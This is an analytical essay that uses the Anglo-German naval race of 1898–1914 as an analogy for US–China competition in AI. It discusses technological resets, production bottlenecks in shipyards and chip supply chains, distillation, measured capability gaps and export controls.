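# The Dreadnought Race as an Analogy for Competition in Advanced AI

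## The naval race of 1898 to 1914 and its use in debates about AI

Between 1898 and 1914 Britain and Germany competed to build battleships in what historians call the Anglo-German naval race. It is also called the dreadnought race, after HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 whose design both navies copied. Britain stayed ahead, but the two countries still went to war in August 1914. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite the race when they discuss the rivalry between the United States and China, either to argue that America must keep its lead or to ask whether competition in AI is an arms race at all.

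### The race in outline

In the 1890s the German navy was small. Britain kept squadrons on five continents and had a fleet larger than any combination of rivals, according to Bellin's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy* (2023). Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of Germany's Imperial Navy Office, wanted a fleet that could put pressure on Britain, and Kaiser Wilhelm II backed him. The Navy Laws of 1898 and 1900 began the expansion. Historian Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), published by 1914-1918-online, gives the planned ratio as two German capital ships to three British. Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers; the latter also had heavy guns but carried less armour so that they could go faster.

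Tirpitz's plan required only two German battleships for every three British ones. According to Matthew Seligmann, a naval historian at Brunel University London, the Royal Navy would need at least 90 battleships to be certain of defeating 60 German ones, and Tirpitz believed that Britain could neither pay for nor crew that many. He expected Britain would then accept Germany as an equal among empires.

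In 1906, HMS *Dreadnought* made earlier battleships obsolete, including Britain's own large stock. Those ships, now known as pre-dreadnoughts, carried a few heavy guns and many lighter ones, while *Dreadnought* had a uniform main battery of heavy guns. Germany adopted the design at once. Its Navy Law of 1906 provided for three large ships a year, and the law of 1908 raised this to four a year for the next four years.

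Alarm broke out in Britain in 1909, when politicians and newspapers suspected Germany of secretly speeding up its construction of warships. The Liberal government responded with a very large shipbuilding programme and raised new taxes in the People's Budget. Germans feared that the Royal Navy would attack without warning and destroy their young fleet in harbour, as it had destroyed Denmark's in the Napoleonic Wars.

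Germany could not match the British response, because its government found new revenue much harder to raise. Richard Haldane, the British war secretary, visited Berlin in February 1912 to explore an agreement, but the talks failed. A growing number of German critics, some of them in the government, wanted to give the army priority again, and policy shifted toward their view in the last years before the war. Bönker counts 45 British dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers in service or under construction when war broke out, against 26 German ones.

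### What makes an arms race

An arms race is an unusually fast military build-up by two or more rivals in response to one another. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes a cycle in which one state shows a new capability and its rivals feel pressure to match it. According to the paper, this cycle can harden each side's view of the other and, under some conditions, make war more likely. A fast build-up alone is not an arms race, since a country may be arming against some third power.

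That condition matters for dating the naval race. Germany built against Britain from 1898, but on Bönker's account the British were thinking mainly of France, Russia and their commitments around the world until well after 1906. German shipbuilding became a primary concern only after the laws of 1906 and 1908. Some revisionist historians go further, arguing that the German fleet hardly troubled the Admiralty, which welcomed the public outcry as a way to get money. Seligmann rejects this. He points out that naval intelligence was assessing the German danger from the start of the century, and that by August 1914 the Royal Navy had ordered 32 dreadnought battleships and stationed all of them facing Germany. The ships' position is strong evidence of British priorities in 1914 but weaker evidence of those in 1902, when intelligence officers could watch Germany closely even if German shipbuilding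 did not determine how many ships Britain built. Bönker and Seligmann both accept that by 1908 each side was building with the other in view.

AI developers are racing to build frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. They need compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. He puts the United States ahead in advanced chips and in the performance of frontier models, and China ahead in generating electricity and in building data centres quickly. The American government uses export controls to keep China from getting the best chips and the machines that make them.

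It is less clear whether each side is responding to the other. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) before the United States does. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces claims of such a Chinese effort almost entirely to people and firms associated with America. They also observe that Washington has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, an odd choice for a government determined to win. Their doubt is about superintelligence, so the two countries could still be competing hard commercially over chips and models. Even so, the situation somewhat resembles the years before 1908, when one party had already entered a race and the other was focused on something else.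 The roles are reversed, since Germany was the challenger and the country now talking of a race is the leader. Rendall and colleagues warn that such talk could draw China in.

### Who compares AI with the naval race

In *AI Race*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch rely on the comparison more than anyone else does. They were responding to the open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They distinguish between definite and indefinite races. A definite race, such as a marathon, has a finish line and a permanent result, and the runners' places along the way hardly matter. An indefinite race never ends, so a runner's place matters at every moment and a loser can always recover. They class the naval race as indefinite, because Germany could answer any British ship with more ships later, and they class AI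 the same way.

They therefore think even a brief Chinese lead would be dangerous. China's leader, Xi Jinping, might expect the advantage to pass and move against Taiwan while it lasted. They call this pressure "temporal claustrophobia", a term from the historian Nick Mulder. A pause in American research could give Xi such an opening, so they argue that the United States should increase its lead unless fears for human survival become overwhelming.

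The naval record supports Prasad and Welch's argument less than they suppose. A race without a finish line can still have an early winner, and Bönker holds that Britain had won the naval race almost as soon as it started. The point about closing windows raises a greater difficulty. He argues that losing the race fed a panic among German elites about their country's place in the world, and that without this panic they would not have taken the risks they took in July 1914. Prasad and Welch recommend that the leader pull away, but a growing lead may be what makes a rival feel that time is running out.

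James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), uses the same episode to argue against the phrase "AI arms race". The idea of an arms race became prominent, he writes, when Britain built warships to keep its advantage and its European competitors built to match or pass it. AI is different, in his view, because it is a software tool that dozens of private firms develop for profit, and there is no agreed measure of who is ahead. Earlier races were simple to measure because anyone could count battleships or missiles. He would drop the term, and notes that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago.

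He objects to the vocabulary but accepts that the two countries compete. He also writes that neither country will enter security negotiations, a claim that is now at least partly out of date. Liu and Widder (2026) report in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* that Presidents Trump and Xi were due to continue a dialogue on AI at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026.

In the debate about China, the dreadnought race also serves as a lesson about naval competition. Bellin, who does not discuss AI, compares the American and Chinese navies, which had 294 and 340 battle force ships respectively in 2023, and warns the United States against the complacency he sees in Britain around 1900.

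The comparison is rare beside the nuclear one. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. The naval race appears to have no comparable literature; Prasad and Welch give it a few paragraphs and Lewis a few lines. Recent writers mostly choose other precedents:

- Ferguson likens the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only America had the atomic bomb, and likens the AI companies to Mafia families.
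- With Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, Ferguson has also compared the two AI powers to empires, in a Foreign Affairs essay that appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026).
- Liu and Widder recall the talk of a "Sputnik moment" in January 2025, after the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a language model.
- Michael Horowitz came closest to the dreadnought era in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), where his parallel was the late-nineteenth-century competition in steel and chemicals.

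The Trump administration prefers the analogy of the space race, which it invoked in its AI Action Plan of 2025. Writers at Lawfare object that the space race had an obvious end, planting a flag on the Moon, and that AI has none. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* also criticises the idea of a single finish line and a single victor. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* offers some evidence for this view, reporting that the most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. The naval race is the better model in this respect, as Prasad and Welch saw, because nobody in 1909 could have named the ship that would end the contest.

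### Four dreadnoughts to two

Prasad and Welch also write that by 1908 Germany had four dreadnoughts to Britain's two. If they mean ships afloat, Germany had overtaken Britain within two years of the type's invention, which conflicts with the other evidence. According to 1914-1918-online, HMS *Dreadnought* was a fleet flagship from 1907, only a year after Germany had added the new type to its building plans. In 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, tried to frighten his colleagues with a forecast of German strength. Even in that forecast, by Bellin's account, Britain would be ahead in 1911 by 16 modern battleships to 13 if it did not build more.

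The German Navy Law of 1908 set a building rate of four ships a year. Four cannot be the total of German orders, because the law of 1906 had already provided for three ships a year. The German figure is therefore almost certainly one year's programme, and the British figure of two is probably the programme for the same year. Prasad and Welch next quote Winston Churchill's joke, also about orders, that the Admiralty demanded six ships, the economists offered four and everyone settled on eight.

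Confusing a naval building programme with the ships in service changes the story of the race. A programme is evidence of what a government intends and thinks it can afford, but the government can fight only with ships in service. In 1908 Germany could lead Britain in new orders and still have fewer ships. People can make the same mistake today by confusing announced data centres with working ones.

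Even accurate ship totals need to specify which ships they include. Seligmann's total of 32 British ships covers only battleships, while Bönker's 45 includes battlecruisers. Neither total reflects quality, although Seligmann stresses that the British kept making each new ship bigger, faster and better armed. Lewis is right that AI is harder to count than a fleet, but counting a fleet was harder than he suggests.

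### How to judge the comparison

A simple way to test a historical analogy is to list the similarities and differences between the two cases, then ask whether the similarities caused the outcome in the older one. People tend to stop after the lists, but similarities support no forecast if none of them caused the earlier outcome.

Predicting that the AI race will end in war because the naval race did assumes that the two races are alike in the ways that matter. Both involve a leading power and a challenger, an expensive technology that changes fast, and much mutual suspicion. But AI has uses across the whole economy, private companies build most of it, and, as Rendall and colleagues note, rivals cannot count it as they count planes or missiles.

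The naval race does not support the prediction that an AI race would lead to war. Bönker concludes that it did not cause the decision for war in 1914, though it spread a hostility that left less room for diplomacy. The nuclear arms race involved the same build-up and suspicion, but Ferguson notes that it stabilised in the arms control negotiations of the 1970s and 1980s, so those features are evidently not enough to produce a war between the rivals. It is still defensible to make the more modest claim that an AI race would make it harder for Washington and Beijing to settle their other disputes.

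A comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ. Hatz found that writers use nuclear history for several purposes that do not require a close likeness, such as borrowing its strategic vocabulary or learning which policies failed. She argues that it is worth knowing if a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would not work for AI. The naval race can be useful in the same way. Tirpitz's calculation of 60 ships against 90 went wrong because he misjudged how much Britain would pay. One can ask whether a plan to outbuild China in data centres rests on a similar guess, even if data centres are not much like battleships.

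## How a new design can erase a leader's lead

When Tirpitz planned for 60 German battleships against 90 British ones, every battleship afloat was of the older type, and Britain had more of them than any rival. After HMS *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906, those ships lost most of their value in a fleet battle. This technological reset shrank Britain's accumulated advantage, and the contest now depended mainly on who could build the new type faster.

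### Ten heavy guns and turbines

A typical pre-dreadnought had four 12-inch guns, a dozen or more medium guns and a top speed of about 18 knots. *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns, eight of which could fire to the same side. Its only other guns were small ones for driving off torpedo boats. Steam turbines, in place of piston engines, gave it a top speed of 21 knots.

Navies expected to fight at longer ranges than before, where medium guns did little damage. Gunners corrected their aim by watching where shells hit the water, which was easier when all the shells came from guns of one size. *Dreadnought*'s extra speed let its captain keep to the range that suited heavy guns. An older ship that met it could fire half as many heavy guns and could neither close the distance nor get away.

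According to 1914-1918-online, the number of dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers became the usual measure of a navy. Older battleships still had some uses. Britain sent many of them to bombard Turkish forts at the Dardanelles in 1915. Germany took six to the Battle of Jutland in 1916, where they slowed the rest of the fleet and British torpedoes sank one.

### The arithmetic of a reset

A simple formula describes the effect:

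effective strength = new ships + *d* × old ships

Here *d* is the value an old ship keeps, as a fraction of a new ship's value. Suppose, in round numbers, that the leader has 40 old ships, the rival has 20, and neither has any new ones.

| Value an old ship keeps (*d*) | Leader's strength | Rival's strength | Lead, in new ships | Years for the rival to draw level if it builds two more new ships a year than the leader |
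|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

When *d* falls to 0.1, the leader is still twice as strong as its rival and would still expect to win a battle fought that day. But its lead has dropped from 20 ship-equivalents to 2, so the rival can erase it by building two new ships.

If the leader also builds, adding *b* new ships a year while the rival adds *r*, its lead after *t* years is 20*d* + (*b* − *r*)*t*. In 1908, Germany probably ordered four ships and Britain two. At those rates, a lead of 20 ships would have lasted ten years, and a lead of 2 would have lasted one year. Over a long period, the ratio between the fleets approaches *b* to *r*, whatever the old fleets were like.

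This helps explain why German shipbuilding alarmed Britain much more in 1909 than in 1900, but 1914-1918-online also points to the destruction of Russian sea power in the war with Japan and the diplomatic realignments of 1904 to 1907, after which Germany stood out more as a threat.

The formula assumes that old ships on both sides lost the same share of their value. Many German pre-dreadnoughts had main guns of only 9.4 or 11 inches, so they may have lost a larger share than the British ones did.

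### Did Britain throw away its own lead?

Critics in Britain blamed the Admiralty for the damage. Sir Frederick Richards, a former First Sea Lord (the navy's professional head), complained that the Admiralty had labelled the whole fleet obsolete when it was a match for nearly all other fleets combined. In the example above, the leader loses 36 ship-equivalents and the rival only 18.

Admiral Sir John Fisher, who became First Sea Lord in 1904, had pushed the design through. He argued that the United States and Japan were about to build such ships anyway, and that Britain should go first because it could build fastest.

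He was right that others were close. In *Jane's Fighting Ships* in 1903, the Italian naval engineer Vittorio Cuniberti had proposed a battleship with a single calibre of heavy gun, so the idea was public. In March 1905 the American Congress authorised two battleships, which the navy designed with eight 12-inch guns each. Japan laid down the *Satsuma* in May 1905, five months before Britain began *Dreadnought*. The Japanese planned to give it twelve 12-inch guns, but because of a shortage most of its heavy guns were 10-inch.

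But neither country hurried. The *Satsuma* and the two American ships entered service only in 1910, so if Britain had waited, its old fleet might have kept its value for another three years. The Admiralty could not have known this in 1905, and waiting would have risked letting another country start first.

Britain completed *Dreadnought* 14 months after laying it down, partly by using gun turrets ordered for two earlier battleships. By October 1909, when Germany commissioned its first dreadnought, the *Nassau*, Britain had four dreadnought battleships and three battlecruisers in service. The next British ships took about two years each, much like the German ones, so Britain's lead came mostly from starting earlier and having more yards.

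The critics' charge also makes more sense in hindsight than it did in 1905, when Germany was not yet the Admiralty's main worry. Tight finances and a search for innovations beyond battlefleet warfare were among the influences on British policy at the time, according to 1914-1918-online. Fisher gave up a large advantage in old ships perhaps three years before he had to, and gained a lead of nearly three years in the new type. That was probably a good exchange, because two other navies were already working on similar ships.

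### What the change cost Germany

The reset also hurt Germany, the challenger. It laid down its last pre-dreadnought in August 1905 and its first dreadnought, *Nassau*, in July 1907, so it began no battleships for almost two years while its designers worked on the new type. Each ship of the *Nassau* class cost about 50% more than its predecessors, and the government was already struggling to raise revenue.

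The new ships were also too big for the Kiel Canal, the German fleet's shortcut between the Baltic and the North Sea, and had to sail around Denmark instead. Germany began widening the canal in 1907 and finished in June 1914, a few weeks before the war.

### Overtaking on the bend

A country that is behind may still welcome a reset. Chinese officials and business writers use the phrase *wandao chaoche*, "overtaking on the bend", for the hope that a driver who cannot pass on the straight will pass at a corner. People often use a related phrase, *huandao chaoche*, "changing lanes to overtake", for electric cars, which let Chinese firms compete without first matching foreign petrol engines. In the formula above, the bend is the moment when *d* falls.

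AI reached a bend of this kind in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. The research organisation Epoch AI rates models on its Epoch Capabilities Index. Since that release, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way.

DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI released its first ones. By comparison, Germany's first dreadnought entered service nearly three years after Britain's. R1 scored 139 on the index, compared with 137 for o1-mini and 143 for the full o1, which OpenAI had released in December. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a fifth of the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which had scored only 126. News of R1 wiped $1 trillion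 off American technology stocks, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026).

R1 came close to the best American system, but whether it caught up depends on the measure. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that R1 briefly matched that system in February 2025, as Business Today (2026) reported. On Epoch's index, no Chinese model led at any time from 2023 to the end of 2025. R1 narrowed the gap there a good deal, to about three points when it came out. By the end of May, DeepSeek had improved R1 by about two points, but OpenAI's newer o3 had raised the top score by four, so the gap had widened slightly, to about five.

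A follower can also narrow the gap without a new design. The newsletter Interconnects attributes the strength of Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, to scaling up known methods well. It contrasts K3 with R1, which came from a laboratory that switched very quickly to a new kind of model.

### How long a frontier model keeps its value

Battleships kept improving after *Dreadnought* appeared in 1906, and within five years newer ships outclassed it. Frontier AI models lose their lead much sooner. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. A company therefore has a few months to charge for an ability before customers can get something similar elsewhere. Kimi K3, which cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, overtook it in one ranking of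 text models seven weeks after Opus 4.8 came out, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

An outdated model can still do everything it did on the day of its release. Like a pre-dreadnought, it loses value only by comparison.

A short lead can still matter if its holder uses it in time. In ChinaTalk's July 2025 interview *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, called the first mover's advantage in AI-assisted cyber security "significant but perishable". The first mover can repair its own software before others attack it, or hide means of attack in an opponent's systems. Those effects could outlast its lead in AI models.

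### Distillation

Developers can also narrow a gap through distillation, in which they send a stronger model many questions and train their own model to give similar answers. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) argues in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that using a strong model to grade a weaker one's answers can also count as distillation. The naval race had no close equivalent. German designers could learn from *Dreadnought*, but Germany still had to build every ship from scratch, whereas distillation transfers some of the stronger model's abilities directly.

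On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

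It is harder to establish how much distillation has helped. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The analyst scaling01 notes that Chinese laboratories' scores on one popular index have risen faster than those of American laboratories since about August to October 2025, which would fit heavy distillation. But scaling01 also offers other explanations, such as that catching up is easier when someone else has already worked out how.

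*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they derive from the United States. The distinction matters for policy because it helps predict what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, it should slow too, because there would be fewer new American models to learn from.

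### The measured gap in months

Analysts measure the gap in months by asking how long ago the best American model was as capable as the best Chinese model is now. To put models on a common scale, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of succeeding at the task is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, then compares the models' abilities with their release dates.

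CAISI used this approach on DeepSeek V4 Pro and again in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from a Beijing company. Epoch's index is based on a similar method, and scaling01 used it to place Kimi K3.

| Chinese model | Date | Source of the estimate | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 |
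| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI | About 6, from the release date of the American model it matched |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | scaling01, on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | scaling01, on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The choice of tests accounts for much of the disagreement. DeepSeek's own results put V4 about two months behind, but CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public, so developers had less chance to prepare for them. Artificial Analysis, a company that rates models, gives 58% of its index's weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, according to scaling01. Kimi K3 does well on those, but in advanced mathematics it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, an American model then seven months old.

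Kimi K3 was also weak in cyber security. In the joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

The most credible estimates of the American lead in the summer of 2026 are therefore four to six months. That is shorter than the six to 12 months that had reassured American leaders, according to Axios, but longer than the "weeks" that some analysts suggested in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Developers in both countries have since released newer models. At the end of November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could be as long as nine months, citing export controls, the state of Chinese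 chips and a crackdown on distillation.

A difference of a few per cent in test scores can take months to close, so percentages can make the gap between the US and China look smaller than it is. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance difference of about 3%, the lowest on record.

All these figures measure past gaps, and China may need longer to reach today's American frontier. scaling01 estimated that the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview 6.6 to 12.5 months after its April 2026 release. The comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test, and American companies may have stronger ones they haven't released.

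### What a new method leaves in place

A new training method lowers the value of existing models and of the know-how specific to the old method. Once a developer publishes the new method, as DeepSeek did with much of its work on R1, rivals can adopt it. Their chips, power supplies and data centres remain useful, and their experienced staff can apply most of their skills to the next kind of model.

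Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. Less compute makes it harder to run experiments, train large models and serve many users. Suppose a leader has ten times as many chips as a follower, and the follower alone discovers a method that makes each chip three times as productive. The leader's advantage falls from tenfold to about 3.3-fold, then returns to tenfold when the leader copies the method. The follower would need a tenfold improvement to match the leader, and would match it only until the leader copied that improvement.

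In 1906 Britain could not turn an old battleship into a dreadnought, but an AI company can use the chips that trained its last model to train a new kind. A new training method would therefore erase less of the leader's lead than *Dreadnought* erased of Britain's, although a new kind of chip could erase more. China's advantage in generating electricity would also survive the change, so not everything that carries over favours the United States. A leader might also use its better models to speed up its research and extend a lead of months.

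The closest naval counterparts to chips are the shipyards and gun works, which Britain could use for the new battleships just as it had for the old.

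## Shipyards before 1914 and chip factories today

A lead in production capacity, such as Britain had in shipyards and gun works, can outlast a lead in existing stock, because stock goes out of date and the side with more capacity replaces it faster. Suppose one navy has 40 ships and builds two a year, while its rival has ten and builds four a year. If every ship is obsolete after ten years, then a decade later the first navy will have 20 useful ships and its rival will have 40.

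AI chips age faster than battleships did. The median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The stock is also young because sales are growing quickly. Since 2024, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, the past year's sales make up about 60% of all computing power ever sold, and a country that stopped receiving chips would lose 60% of its share of the world total in a year.

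### What a dreadnought needed

A yard built the hull on a slip, a sloping berth from which it launched the ship. The ship also needed armour plate, heavy guns, gun mountings and skilled workers, from riveters to the fitters who assembled the machinery. A mounting carried, turned and loaded the guns inside an armoured turret. *Dreadnought* had five turrets with two heavy guns each, and Scientific American's *Disposition of Guns in Dreadnoughts* lists six later British battleships with the same layout.

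In Britain, gun mountings were the scarcest part. Britain sped up *Dreadnought* by using turrets ordered for the two *Lord Nelson* class pre-dreadnoughts. The manufacturers then had to make replacements, which delayed those two ships until 1908, according to the reference site NavWeaps. According to the warship blog Naval Gazing, Britain built *Dreadnought* quickly to show that it could outbuild any challenger. The demonstration was slightly misleading, since Britain could not have repeated it without more turrets.

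By April 1909 only two firms, Vickers and the Elswick Ordnance Works, had supplied the navy with 12-inch gun mountings. McKenna told Parliament that month that they had enough capacity for the current year's programme, according to Hansard (1909), the official record of debates. The government wanted to be able to order four dreadnoughts beyond the four already funded. It had been in contact with both firms since November, and they began extending their plant in February. In May McKenna said the extension would cover the four extra ships (Hansard, 1909). A third firm, the Coventry Ordnance Works, had the necessary plant but no order. McKenna promised it a trial order in April, but in July he still could not say whether it had received one (Hansard, 1909).

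Slips were easier to find. McKenna said the Clyde yards alone could build six dreadnoughts, according to the Taranaki Herald's *Capacity for Warships* (1909). In a debate preserved in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, he also admitted that state dockyard slips had stood idle from September to January. Vickers expected to complete three dreadnoughts in three years and then one every six months, but it could make guns for seven in the first three years, enough to arm four ships built by other yards.

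German capacity had grown quickly. In March 1909 McKenna said that Germany, which two years earlier had had almost no slips big enough for a dreadnought, now had 14 and was building three more. Krupp, the steel and arms manufacturer, and other large firms could supply the parts for eight battleships a year. Herbert Asquith, the prime minister, said in the same debate that Britain could no longer build in 24 months what took Germany 30. Hansard (1910) records an opposition member reading these statements back to the House a year later. Both ministers were defending a bigger budget, and British forecasts of German shipbuilding proved too high. But the loss of the six-month advantage fits the *Nassau*'s building time of about 27 months.

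### The scarcest input

A country's yearly output depends on whichever input runs out first. To find it, divide the yearly supply of each input by the amount one ship needs:

ships per year = the smallest of (supply of an input ÷ amount needed per ship)

If a country has ten slips and each ship occupies one for two years, it can build five ships a year. But if each ship needs five turrets and the country makes only 20 a year, it can complete only four. More slips would not raise output, but five more turrets a year would allow a fifth ship. Beyond 25 turrets a year, the slips would be the limit again.

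The example's 20 turrets are close to British capacity early in 1909, when two firms could apparently arm about four new dreadnoughts a year. But the example understates how many ships each slip could handle. Workers finished a real ship afloat after its launch, so one slip could take more than one ship in two years.

By McKenna's figures, Germany could build more ships than it was ordering. Even if each hull occupied a slip for the full 30 months, its 14 slips could produce 5.6 ships a year, and Krupp and the other firms could supply parts for eight. The law of 1908 provided for only four. Revenue was therefore Germany's scarcest input, and construction could have sped up at once if the government had raised more. Britain was short of gun mountings, and the government got manufacturers to expand before it placed the orders.

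### From gun turrets to memory

Chip factories print logic dies, the parts that do the calculating, on silicon discs called wafers. Lithography machines project the patterns onto the wafer, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the logic dies. Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory into one unit.

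Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of memory. A manufacturer with 2,000 dies and 4,000 stacks has enough dies for 1,000 chips but enough memory for only 500.

Memory and packaging were the scarce inputs for AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. They could get more logic dies by outbidding makers of other products, but more memory and packaging required new production capacity. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC raised its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Micron, one of the three main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, has sold its entire output through 2026, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks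 Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure*.

When one shortage eases, another input can become the limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* projects that advanced logic will become a more serious limit as new chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to a finer manufacturing process. For now, lithography machines limit production less. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes about 700 EUV machines by 2031, enough in theory to make chips that draw 780 to 870 gigawatts. It forecasts 373 gigawatts, because other inputs run short first and some of the machines make other products.

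Finished chips still need electricity and buildings. Ferguson lists power and skilled labour among the constraints on the AI race, and notes that the supply of electricians who can build data centres is limited.

### Suppliers abroad

The yards, gun works and mounting shops that built British dreadnoughts were in Britain, under one government. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but TSMC makes nearly all of them, mainly in Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. Two of the three main memory suppliers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean.

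The American lead in capacity therefore depends partly on other countries. An earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan would stop most deliveries of new chips to American companies, and their existing chips would soon be out of date. The factories TSMC is building in Arizona, Japan and Germany will reduce this danger but not remove it while most of the company's facilities remain in Taiwan.

China depends on imported chips too. Epoch AI estimates, in a study listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. The estimate covers the whole economy. For AI alone, the United States could well lose more, since it receives far more of the advanced chips made in Taiwan.

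### Export controls in late 2026

The United States can restrict sales of chips to China, and with its allies it also controls the machines and memory needed to make them. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. Britain had no comparable way to slow German shipbuilding before 1914, because Germany made more steel than Britain did and Krupp produced its own armour and guns.

American policy on chip exports has changed several times. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, tightened the rules in 2023, and in April 2025 extended them to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It then relaxed the restrictions. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China, and a rule in January 2026 let officials consider licences case by case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export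 Control Landscape* (2026) notes that Congress was meanwhile becoming more interested in restricting China's remote access to advanced chips, and describes these as mixed signals about American aims.

The controls covered the sale of chips but not the renting of computing time, so Chinese companies could legally use restricted chips remotely in other countries' data centres. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models this way in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites.

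On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued new rules to restrict indirect access to American AI. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and certain other countries must identify their end users (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, ABC News, 2026). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements because the department sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the measure as an interim final rule, so officials may still revise it.

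A week earlier Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. The most advanced American chips remain banned from sale there. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The Senate is considering other bills, including one to make the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

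### How large the lead in compute is

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Measured in units of the H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also puts the figure at 4% for 2026, though it assumes that Huawei will make two million chips.

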